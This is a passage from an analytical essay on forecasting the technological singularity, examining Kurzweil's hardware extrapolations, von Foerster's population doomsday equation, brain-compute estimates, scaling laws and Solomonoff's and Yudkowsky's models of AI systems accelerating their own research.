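The first term under the root is the accumulation of new shocks. The second comes from estimating the slope slightly wrong, which adds to the error every year. The new shocks dominate when the record is long and the horizon short, but the slope error overtakes them once the horizon is longer than the record. Farmer and Lafond tested a fuller version, in which shocks can persist from one year to the next, on 53 technologies. They made forecasts from past dates for years whose outcomes they already knew, and the errors had about the spread the theory predicted.

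Suppose, for illustration, that performance typically strays from its trend by about 26% a year, or 0.1 on a log10 scale. A 26-year forecast would then typically miss by a factor of about 4 if based on a century of data, or about 9 if based on ten years. For a forecast based on a century of data to typically miss by a factor of 570, the yearly shocks would have to be about threefold, which is larger than the yearly growth itself. Random variation around a correct trend is therefore a poor explanation of Kurzweil's miss. He had the wrong trend, mostly because he extrapolated the curvature of past growth as well as its slope, and an error in curvature grows faster with time than an error in slope.

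### Milestones on two logarithmic axes

Kurzweil bases his case for acceleration on the history of life as well as on computers. His "Countdown to Singularity" chart runs from the origin of life to the personal computer, and its milestones seem to converge on the present whenever one draws it. In the 2001 essay, he described the same pattern, writing that the first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. By the year 1000, in his account, a paradigm shift took a century or two, and by 2000 only a few years.

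A straight line like the one on that chart is easy to produce by choosing which events to list. Suppose a historian lists one event from four billion years ago, one from two billion and one from one billion, and continues until the last decade, with each event half as old as the one before. The list needs only about thirty entries. The gap after each event is half the event's age, so the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The historian would get this line whether change was speeding up, holding steady or slowing down, because the line depends only on how the historian spaced the events.

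The axes also help produce the trend. The next milestone after an event must have happened before today, so the gap between them can't be longer than the event's age. Half of the chart is therefore empty whichever events are chosen.

Historians list the personal computer and the World Wide Web separately, though they are only a couple of decades apart, while hundreds of millions of years of bacterial evolution may get one entry or none. Some of this difference is due to importance, but some is clearly due to what people remember and what evidence survives. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who drew up a similar list of accelerating events in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), warned that differences in how people remember recent and distant events could create an illusion of acceleration.

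Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled milestone lists himself, argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that Kurzweil's exponentials are the early parts of S-curves. Sandberg counts Modis among those who see the singularity as an inflexion point, where change stops accelerating and begins to slow. Modis may be right, but we can't locate the midpoint from the milestone lists, and a turning point estimated from subjective milestones has the same weakness as a singularity estimated from them.

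Kurzweil argues that the pattern does not depend on his own choices. In the 2005 book he plotted fifteen lists from different authors and reference works, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, and all of them showed the same acceleration. This answers the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but it does much less to address the memory problem. All fifteen lists come from modern people who look back from the same date and learned much the same history, so the lists could agree perfectly and still share the same bias.

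Acceleration over human history is nonetheless real, and we can measure it in world population without choosing any milestones. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, estimates that some ten thousand years ago the population took about 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. At the growth rate of the late twentieth century, it would have taken around sixty. The best-known forecast that extrapolated such an acceleration to infinity was also about population.

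### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They started from a simple idea about cooperation. Animals in a crowded habitat compete, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment and grow faster. If the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the population N, then dN/dt is roughly proportional to N², and N reaches infinity at a finite date. Their fitted equation was

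N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The time to the next doubling is about half the time left until doomsday, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

The curve typically deviated from the data by only 7% over almost two thousand years, and the standard error on the doomsday date was 5.5 years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted that date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They pointed out that a forecaster in 1960 needed to extrapolate only 4% beyond the last observation.

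For decades the forecast did well. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, the half-way point. For 2023 the formula gave about 50 billion people, but the actual population was 8.06 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before the doomsday date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion, while the United Nations projects about 8.3 billion.

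Writers disagree about when growth left the hyperbola. The 2019 SSC Podcast essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* gives its date in the title, Sandberg dates the departure to the 1970s, and Yakovenko puts it after 2000. These dates can all be roughly right because they rest on different measures. The population's growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, whereas a hyperbola requires it to keep rising. By the mid-1970s the rate was lower than the formula required. But the population had been above the curve and took another twenty years to fall below it, so anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the forecast's failure late.

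Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which population grows hyperbolically because more people produce more technology, technology raises output, and the extra output supports more people at the same subsistence income. This loop broke down from the 1960s onwards, when people in more and more countries had smaller families as they grew richer, so the extra output raised incomes instead of supporting more people. Sandberg also reports the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen's view that people shifted from having many children to investing more in each one. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for smaller families, averaging just above two children, but they expected society to need a deliberate control mechanism, which they named a "peoplo-stat" and which most countries managed without.

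Sandberg's survey includes another model, by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, in which hyperbolic growth is only a phase that can end in two ways, both consistent with the same early data. If resources run short first, the population levels off and probably declines. If the population becomes large while resources remain, growth turns into a double exponential.

The estimated date was also less certain than it looked. On a plot of 1/N against time, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. Yakovenko finds such a line between about 1800 and 2000, and it reaches zero in 2030. But the population followed a much slower curve before 1700, so von Foerster and colleagues had fitted one hyperbola across a period in which the growth pattern changed. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette got decent fits to the data up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and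 2050 by letting the exponent vary between 0.88 and 1.14. The standard error of 5.5 years assumed that the hyperbola was the right curve, so it didn't include the chance that population growth would stop following that curve.

Yakovenko also extrapolates a fitted curve, but he replaces the singularity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. His curve fits the data well from 1700 to 2023. But the world has been adding about 70 million people a year, and at that rate the population would pass his maximum by about 2026. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths instead of fitting a single curve, expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

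### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Kurzweil has forecast many things besides chip prices, and he has graded himself generously. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he assessed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total.

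Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade the predictions in the same book. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), they rated a little over 40% of the statements about 2009 true or weakly true, and slightly more than that false or weakly false. In *Assessing Kurzweil Predictions About 2019* (2020), they found more than half of that year's predictions clearly wrong. Volunteers from an internet forum are not perfect judges, and many of the statements are vague enough to argue about. Kurzweil also gave himself credit for technologies that arrived a year or two late or existed without being widespread. Even so, his own score of 86% is too far above the volunteers' figure of about 40% to be accepted. Getting 40% of specific claims right ten years ahead is arguably a good record. Accuracy dropped at twenty years, as one would expect from Farmer and Lafond's work on forecast errors.

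Kurzweil's 2001 essay made a few checkable forecasts. He expected supercomputers to reach his estimate of the human brain's computing speed by 2010, and they did so in 2012 by peak speed or 2013 by measured speed. He expected personal computers to reach it by around 2020, but a high-end gaming card in 2022 was still 30 times too slow. Supercomputers improved faster than computing power per dollar partly because governments could buy bigger machines. He also predicted that by the second decade of the century computers would read on their own and model what they had read, which was a much bolder claim in 2001 than any number on his chart. Language models made it broadly true at the very end of that decade or shortly after.

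Kurzweil's most famous forecast, human-level AI by 2029, has held up better than the hardware curve it rests on. His criterion is a demanding Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who question it and human volunteers by text can't tell which is which, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In the 2024 book, he cites a 2018 survey in which the experts' combined estimate for human-level AI was around 2060. He adds that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus came down from the 2040s and 2050s to match his 2029 by May 2022. Metaculus (July 2026) shows August 2028 for a weak form of general AI and October 2032 for a stronger one. His forecast could still prove wrong, but forecasters moved a long way towards a date he published in 1999, while computing per dollar fell further behind his formula.

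## Does a curve of computing power measure intelligence?

If human-level AI arrives near Kurzweil's date even though hardware is slower than he predicted, either he was lucky or intelligence depends less directly on computing power per dollar than his graph implies.

A graph of AI progress can plot hardware, performance on particular tasks, or general ability, which is what people usually mean by human-level AI. Kurzweil plots hardware and draws conclusions about general ability. Hardware has a clear unit, calculations per second, since two identical machines do twice as many as one. Measures of task performance, such as a chess rating or the share of exam questions a program gets right, are easy to collect but depend on the choice of tasks and the method of scoring.

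General ability has no agreed unit, and Ord points out that researchers do not even agree on what to measure. Most test many separate skills with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by the proportion solved. Even if they agreed on the skills, they would have to decide how much weight to give mathematics against conversation, for example. The AI researcher François Chollet argues instead that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. On his view, two systems with identical scores could differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times more training data.

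### Where the software was supposed to come from

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called brain-level hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. To copy the brain's software, scientists would first scan a frozen brain one very thin layer at a time, recording every neuron and connection. Later, robots the size of blood cells, which he expected by 2030, would scan a living brain from inside its capillaries.

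This plan makes a hardware curve more informative. Kurzweil expected scanners to improve exponentially too, so the software would arrive on a predictable schedule, like the chips.

AI developers instead train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the strengths of the connections after each wrong prediction of the next word, until the network predicts well. This did not require reading the design out of a brain. Brain mapping is still far from Kurzweil's goal. The wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which neuroscientists published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of his figure for a human. In his essay, Kurzweil also proposed training massive neural networks and having them read all the world's literature, but he listed this among several possibilities and called copying the brain the "most compelling scenario".

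The line for the human brain on Kurzweil's graph marks a speed, the number of calculations per second needed to run a mind, but training a network takes a total number of calculations, however fast the machine performs them. A computer running at Kurzweil's speed for the brain for thirty years would perform about 2×10^25 calculations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A developer needs to train a model only once and can then copy it. Kurzweil foresaw this copying and gave the example of a speech recogniser that took years to train but that anyone could then download in seconds.

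The size of the largest training run depends on the budget as well as on how much computing a dollar buys, and budgets have grown very quickly. A company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars can therefore obtain capable software long before $1,000 buys a brain's worth of hardware. This is probably part of why Kurzweil's forecast for AI has held up better than his forecast for chips.

### How much computing does a brain do?

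The position of the brain line also depends on how one converts living tissue into calculations. Moravec started from the retina because its function is comparatively well understood. About a million fibres carry its signals to the brain, each indicating edges or motion in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images per second. According to Moravec, a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger by volume, which gives it 10^14 instructions per second.

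In an earlier calculation, Moravec started from the same billion operations for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, which gave 10^13, a tenth of his later figure. Kurzweil estimated 2×10^16 events in the tissue, while Moravec estimated the steps an efficient program needs to do the same job. If programmers learned to detect edges with ten instructions instead of a hundred, Moravec's estimate would fall tenfold and Kurzweil's would not change.

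Joseph Carlsmith made a more thorough attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the answer in floating-point operations per second, a standard measure of arithmetic speed. One method, which adds up the computing needed to reproduce the signalling between neurons and the learning that changes it, gave about 10^13 to 10^17. In a summary for his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he judged that 10^15 is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be needed.

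The table shows when $1,000 would buy each amount of computing power if the average AI chip of late 2025 kept doubling in price-performance every 1.7 years. It treats instructions, floating-point operations and 8-bit operations as equivalent, which favors the hardware.

| Estimate for one brain | Calculations per second | Year when $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's later figure | 10^14 | between 2023 and 2025 |
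| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" | 10^15 | about 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2×10^16 | about 2037 |
| Carlsmith's unlikely upper level | 10^21 | about 2064 |

An error of a factor of 100 in the brain estimate equals about 6.6 doublings. That shifts the crossing date by about 7 years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, and by about 13 years if it doubles every two years. Carlsmith's two levels differ by a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at the faster pace and 40 at the slower one. Kurzweil's view that such errors matter little was reasonable for the doubling times he expected, but chips have improved more slowly, so each factor of 10 of uncertainty about the brain now shifts the date by more years.

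### What another doubling buys

If no brain estimate gives a reliable threshold, we can instead ask how ability changes as computing power grows. Moravec argued that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. In his own field, robotics, laboratories worked with about one million instructions per second until 1990. By the mid-1990s, expensive workstations were a hundred times faster, and robots began to manage tasks such as driving long distances.

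Chess programs offer a cleaner measurement of how computing power affects performance. Each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. This pattern has held over a wide range, but it must end somewhere, because a computer that had solved chess could not play any better.

Go was different at first. The best Go programs of the 1990s relied on hand-written knowledge, and some gained nothing from a faster processor. In the following decade, programmers switched to Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program judges a move by playing out many games from that point, partly at random. Because of this change in software, Go programs also began to gain a fairly steady number of points per doubling of computing power.

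For language models, the usual measure is loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in training compute, the total number of calculations used in training. The exponent was about 0.05, so ten times as much compute reduced the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor, a minimum loss that remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. They also found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training text, and that a better balance between the two achieved a lower loss with the same compute.

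The general pattern has held, but it now describes a smaller part of how developers build AI. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a program can check. The laws for text prediction do not cover that stage. They also do not show which tasks a model with a given loss will be able to do, which is what a forecaster most wants to know.

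### Does ability rise only with the logarithm of resources?

Some sceptics of a sudden takeoff generalise the chess pattern, arguing that each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of ability. Adding two gigabytes of memory to a home computer in the late 2000s brought about as much noticeable benefit as adding half a megabyte some twenty years earlier, although it was roughly 4,000 times as much memory. A programmer can do much more in two years than in one, but hardly more in 366 days than in 365. Among animals, going from worms with hundreds of neurons to vertebrates with billions took repeated multiplications of brain size.

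If the rule holds for AI, exponential growth in hardware produces only linear gains in ability. The sceptics add that computers already help to design their successors, and that this feedback has produced ordinary exponential growth in hardware, with no explosion.

The examples are sensible, but they don't define "the same increase". It could mean that each doubling adds the same amount to ability, which makes ability a logarithm of resources. It could also mean that each doubling raises ability by the same percentage, which is a power law, so exponentially growing resources produce exponentially growing ability. The memory upgrades don't show which is right, because the only measure of benefit is how the computer felt to its owner. People judge many things by ratios, so a sound with ten times the energy seems only somewhat louder.

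In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the outcome the logarithmic version implies, which he called the "intelligence fizzle", and then argued against it. Suppose an AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gets back a gain of log(w). If it reinvests that gain, the total becomes log(w + log(w)). When w is 1,000, the first result is 6.908 and the second is 6.915. Further rounds add almost nothing, so self-improvement stalls almost immediately.

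Yudkowsky replies with an example from human evolution. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms, or how the brain processes information. Whatever the exact share, our ancestors did not need a brain a hundred times larger to get from ape-like thinking to ours. This counts against any rule that each step in intelligence requires multiplying the hardware.

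He also asks why the brain grew. It uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a mutation that made thinking more efficient could have let a smaller brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, natural selection should have favored the smaller brain. Hominid brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made additional neurons more valuable. The same effect appeared in the Go programs within a few years, compared with a few million for hominids.

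A sceptic can answer that the human jump was a one-time gain. Chimpanzees already had excellent vision, movement and social reasoning, and the main thing they lacked was the capacity for language and symbols. Once our ancestors acquired it, they could pass knowledge on, and a large population could accumulate over centuries what no single person could discover. On this account, the moon landing depended more on writing and on billions of people than on individual intelligence, and an AI that already handles language has no comparable gain left to make.

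Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed such thresholds but doubts that they have crossed all the important ones. People still pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, through speech and practice, whereas AI systems could copy them exactly. He concedes that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains. The comparison with chimpanzees is a good argument against a universal logarithmic rule, but it is a single case and provides no scale for measuring ability, so it can't be used to estimate how fast an AI would improve.

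Yudkowsky also called attempts to predict AI from graphs of Moore's law "entirely pointless", because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do. He was right that no fixed threshold exists, but he went too far in dismissing the hardware. He wrote that AI had always been mostly about software, but over the following decade developers made much of their progress by training similar kinds of network on vastly more computing power. Thompson and colleagues also traced large gains to computing power. A hardware curve is useful evidence about what developers will be able to try, but much weaker evidence about when they will succeed.

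### The same progress on three scales

Ord uses chess to illustrate a deeper problem with the dispute over logarithmic returns. An Elo rating is itself a logarithm of a player's strength, where strength is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

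Suppose a chess program gains 40 points a year and starts 800 points behind a human champion whose strength stays fixed. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

| Year | Rating lead over the champion | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 30 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 40 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The three columns describe the same program, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the percentage of games won follows an S-curve. Someone who plotted only the percentage might conclude that progress had stalled after year 30, when the win rate was only approaching its 100% maximum. Scores on any benchmark capped at 100% flatten in the same way, so a plateau near the top is not evidence that the system has stopped improving.

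The choice of scale also changes what "logarithmic returns" means. A gain of 120 Elo points doubles the odds of winning. If each doubling of computing power added 120 points, the odds would rise in direct proportion to computing power. At 60 points per doubling, they would rise with its square root. In either case, a sceptic could describe the results as logarithmic returns and an enthusiast could describe them as exponential improvement. The same disagreement could arise over the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one rating.

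This difficulty mostly doesn't affect hardware, because its unit has a plain meaning. Whether the doubling time of computing per dollar shrank during the twentieth century is a question of fact, even if historians disagree about the data. But nobody can say whether intelligence is doubling faster than it used to without first choosing a scale, and a different scale can reverse the answer.

### What survives a change of scale

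Ord identifies one feature that usually doesn't depend on the choice: whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. Let A be one measure of ability and B its logarithm. If A grows exponentially, B grows in a straight line. If A grows double exponentially, B grows only exponentially, so even "faster than exponential" depends on the measure. But suppose that A follows a hyperbola:

dA/dt = A², so A = 1/(t* − t)

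B = ln A, so dB/dt = e^B

Here t* is the date of the singularity, and time is measured in years. A thousandth of a year before t*, A is 1,000 and B is 6.9. A millionth of a year before t*, A is 1,000,000 and B is 13.8. B falls further and further behind A, but it still passes every finite level before t*, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

The result requires each measure to be unbounded whenever the other is. Ratings and odds meet this condition as a pair, but neither does when paired with a percentage score. The result is also of limited use for reading real data, because it concerns behaviour at infinity and Ord expects any actual system to leave the model's curve before then.

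Ord's counterexample is the average time a system works between failures, a common engineering measure of reliability. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a year. At first it fails once in every 10 tasks. After five years it fails once in 20, after nine years once in 100, and after ten years never. The average number of tasks between failures grows hyperbolically to infinity, even though the percentage correct rises in a straight line to 100. Reaching infinity only means that the system no longer fails on the test, and it may still be hopeless at anything else. METR, which evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for the length of task they can complete, which Ord considers somewhat similar to time between failures.

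Physicists call this kind of singularity a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the way they describe a system and disappears under another description. The first mathematical account of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing becomes infinite there.

Computing power and general ability may fail Ord's condition too. He argues that even unlimited "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, might not make a system good at every intellectual task. With present methods, it could remain weak at tasks that have no clean way to score answers automatically. In that case, computing power could go to infinity without general ability passing the human level in every field.

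## Why would the trend change once AI systems do the research?

An AI system would not have to be good at everything to disturb Kurzweil's curve. It would only have to be good at the research that improves computers and AI. The usual argument that this would change the trend has four steps:

1. People produced every point on the curve, and human brains thought no faster in 2000 than in 1900.
2. Because that speed never varied, the data cannot show how much the trend depends on it.
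3. AI researchers would not have a fixed speed. They would run faster on the better computers they helped to design.
4. The curve therefore need not hold once AI systems do the research, however well it fitted before.

Computing power per dollar may double after a fixed number of calendar years, or after a fixed number of years of researchers' thinking. With human researchers, both rules predict the same trend. Similarly, if someone has only ever driven a car at 50 kilometres an hour, the car's records can't show whether its tyres wear out by the hour or by the kilometre. Both rules fit the records perfectly, and their predictions differ only when somebody drives faster.

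This conclusion removes a reason for trusting the old curve but doesn't provide a new curve. To conclude that growth would speed up, one also has to assume that thinking time was a major limit on progress.

### From Good to the "infinity point"

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He did not give an equation for it or say how fast it would be, but he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

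Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supplied equations. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, started from a trend like Kurzweil's but slower, with the cost of computing halving every four years. He attributed that pace to a community of computer scientists of constant size. If AI systems doubled the size of the community, he reasoned, the cost would halve every two years instead. His model is

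dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human part counted as 1. The amount of computing a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers. If R is 0.1, a year's budget at starting prices buys the equivalent of a tenth of the human community. A is 0.173, which makes the cost halve every four years when c is 1. Combining the equations gives

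dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The c² is the same kind of term that made the population reach infinity in von Foerster's model. For any positive R, the research community also reaches infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

For his main case, he guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. After forty years of halving, the price of ten thousand such machines would be $100 million. With a budget of $10 million a year, R would be 0.1, and the infinity point would come about 11 years later. The community takes a little over five years to double and another four and a half to reach ten times its original size. It passes a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity point.

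Solomonoff did not believe the model's prediction of infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he estimated hundredfold growth in those 11 years instead. He also identified the model's assumption most likely to fail, which was that new technologies would keep making computing cheaper.

His equations change only the number of researchers. In an afterthought, he suggested that a machine n times larger would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than scientists who have to talk to each other. He offered no measurements to support this, and it isn't obvious from how large human organisations perform.

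Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the hardware trend differently from Kurzweil. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he extrapolated it to estimate when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive, and said he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030. He did not extend the curve further because he expected that "our models must be discarded" at that point. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials faster still would be as large a step beyond people as people were beyond animals.

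Vinge also considered what would happen if machine intelligence proved impossible, or needed far more hardware than most people thought. In that case, he expected the hardware curves to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex design work. He therefore expected the trend to change with or without machine intelligence. But chips kept improving well past the early 2000s without human-level AI, so ordinary design software went further than he expected.

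Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", whose opening lines contain the whole argument. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes these lines, which include the same three versions of Moore's law as *Can Intelligence Explode?*, with doublings every two calendar years, two years of work or two subjective years of work. Under the last version, once AI systems of human ability do the research, the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky arrived at a date of 2021.

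### Researchers who run on their own chips

Twelve years later Yudkowsky turned those lines into a differential equation, in a blog post called *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Let s be the speed of computers, and choose the unit of time so that Moore's law is

s = e^t

For a doubling time of 18 months, the unit is about 26 months. Now replace calendar time t with y, the total time that researchers have experienced:

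s = e^y

For human researchers y equals t, so no historical data could tell the two equations apart. But suppose the researchers are software running on the latest chips. When the chips are s times as fast, the researchers experience time s times as fast, so

dy/dt = s = e^y

Multiplying both sides by e^(−y) and integrating gives

y = −ln(C − t), and therefore s = 1/(C − t)

where C is a constant. If the speed starts at 1, C is 1, and both y and s reach infinity after one unit of time, or 26 months. Adding up whole doublings of 18, 9 and 4.5 months and so on gives 36 months, because that method keeps the researchers at their old speed until each doubling is complete.

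The same substitution works for any research curve. The table's left column shows how chip speed would grow with human researchers, and the right column shows the growth if the researchers ran on the chips. Speed starts at 1 in every case.

| Human researchers | Researchers running on the chips |
|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 1 |
| √(1 + t) | 1 + t/2 |
| 1 + t | e^t |
| e^t | 1/(1 − t) |

If there is any progress, the new curve rises faster than the old one, but it goes to infinity only in the last row. In the second row, the researchers keep getting faster, but their percentage gains steadily shrink.

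If research makes no progress, the loop stalls, because faster thinking no longer leads to faster chips. Yudkowsky gave the example of chips that stagnate for ten years before a breakthrough. The simulated researchers would also need ten years of their own time to reach it, but at a thousand times human speed, that would be less than four days of calendar time. If chips had instead reached a permanent limit, the researchers would stay at their final speed forever.

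Yudkowsky said this was "not supposed to be a realistic vision of the future". He had assumed that the researchers' robots, their factories and the customers who pay for the chips all sped up together. The mathematics also covers only faster minds and leaves out better ones, which he considered the interesting part. Someone would try to make the simulated researchers more intelligent, and cheaper computing would make it possible to run more of them. Nor did he mean the infinity literally, since known physics does not allow infinite computation in finite time. But the derivation does prove the narrower point that exponential growth in the past is compatible with much steeper growth in the future, without any change in how hard the research is.

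### But computers already help to design computers

Chip engineers have used computers for decades, so the trend might already seem to include the feedback loop. Kurzweil based his equations on that idea, and Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, used it to argue against Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky replied with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend is persuaded to invest and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, but he spends the $500 too. His past earnings have raised his present earnings, so there is a loop of sorts, but his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. To test whether a loop is strong, Yudkowsky suggested giving the friend extra money and seeing whether his income keeps rising as a result.

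Yudkowsky then applied the test to Intel. He imagined that its engineers could use only computers from 1998, ten years out of date, or that they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but not copy the design. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to about 19 in the first case and about 17 in the second. Kurzweil's equations imply that the engineers with the 2018 machines would gain knowledge about 100 times as fast, because computing power grows by a factor of about 100 in ten years if it doubles every 18 months.

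Yudkowsky did not work at Intel and invited correction from anyone who did. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 computer. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together and pay a bit more, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technology might be a problem. The commenter was probably right that old machines would slow research more than Yudkowsky guessed. But future acceleration depends on how much research would gain from better machines, and there his guess is more plausible, because research can depend heavily on a tool and still gain little from improving it.

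Unlike human researchers, simulated researchers would think and work 64 times as fast if they received chips six doublings ahead of their own. Everything else in Yudkowsky's imaginary economy would also run 64 times as fast. Kurzweil's equations fit that world much better than they fit Intel in 2008.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky at length in 2008, replied to the post that growth doesn't accelerate in every loop where each factor encourages the next. He also complained that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

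He was right that a feedback loop need not produce lasting growth. Suppose a 1% improvement in chips helps engineers find a further 0.5%, which helps them find another 0.25%, and so on. The total gain levels off at about 2%, double the original improvement. Yudkowsky accepted that most self-improving systems would level off like this, so they disagreed about how strong the feedback would be once AI systems did the research.

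### The curve or what lies beneath it

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil in person why the graph of Moore's law stayed on the same trend past the points where $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand, and then a billion, human brains. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep Moore's law going, and seemed to suggest that improving chips might become harder at the same rate as the machines became better at it. This was an off-the-cuff answer from 2001, and Yudkowsky warns against treating it as Kurzweil's settled view.

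That answer treats the curve as the basic fact and superintelligence as whatever keeps progress on the curve. Yudkowsky thinks this is backwards, and argues by analogy with the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. It seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped, employers and workers began to plan for rising prices, and the old relationship shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued more generally that a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another, so predicting the effect of a policy change requires a model of the people whose behaviour produced the pattern.

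For Moore's law, human researchers correspond to the old policy. Yudkowsky wants a model of how hard each chip improvement is and how quickly researchers of a given ability can make it. The model would produce the familiar curve, and the curve would change when the researchers did.

Defenders of the curve can answer that nobody has measured "difficulty" or "knowledge", whereas the transistors on a chip can be counted. They can also appeal to what forecasters call the outside view, which means predicting from past results instead of imagining the steps ahead. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they ask when they finished last year than if they imagine each trip to the shops. By the same reasoning, a long record of chip prices should give better forecasts than an elaborate theory about minds that don't exist yet.

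Yudkowsky replies with an extreme case, a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours. He thinks physics would allow this because signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. It would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. It is hard to believe that such a mind would still need exactly 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

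I think this refutes the idea that chip progress depends only on the passage of time. It doesn't tell us how much faster progress would be, because someone still has to build and test the chips. The outside view is also problematic because its answer depends on which past events one compares the future with. Kurzweil chooses Moore's law, and Hanson chooses the great transitions in economic history. Another participant in these debates chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has yet come true.

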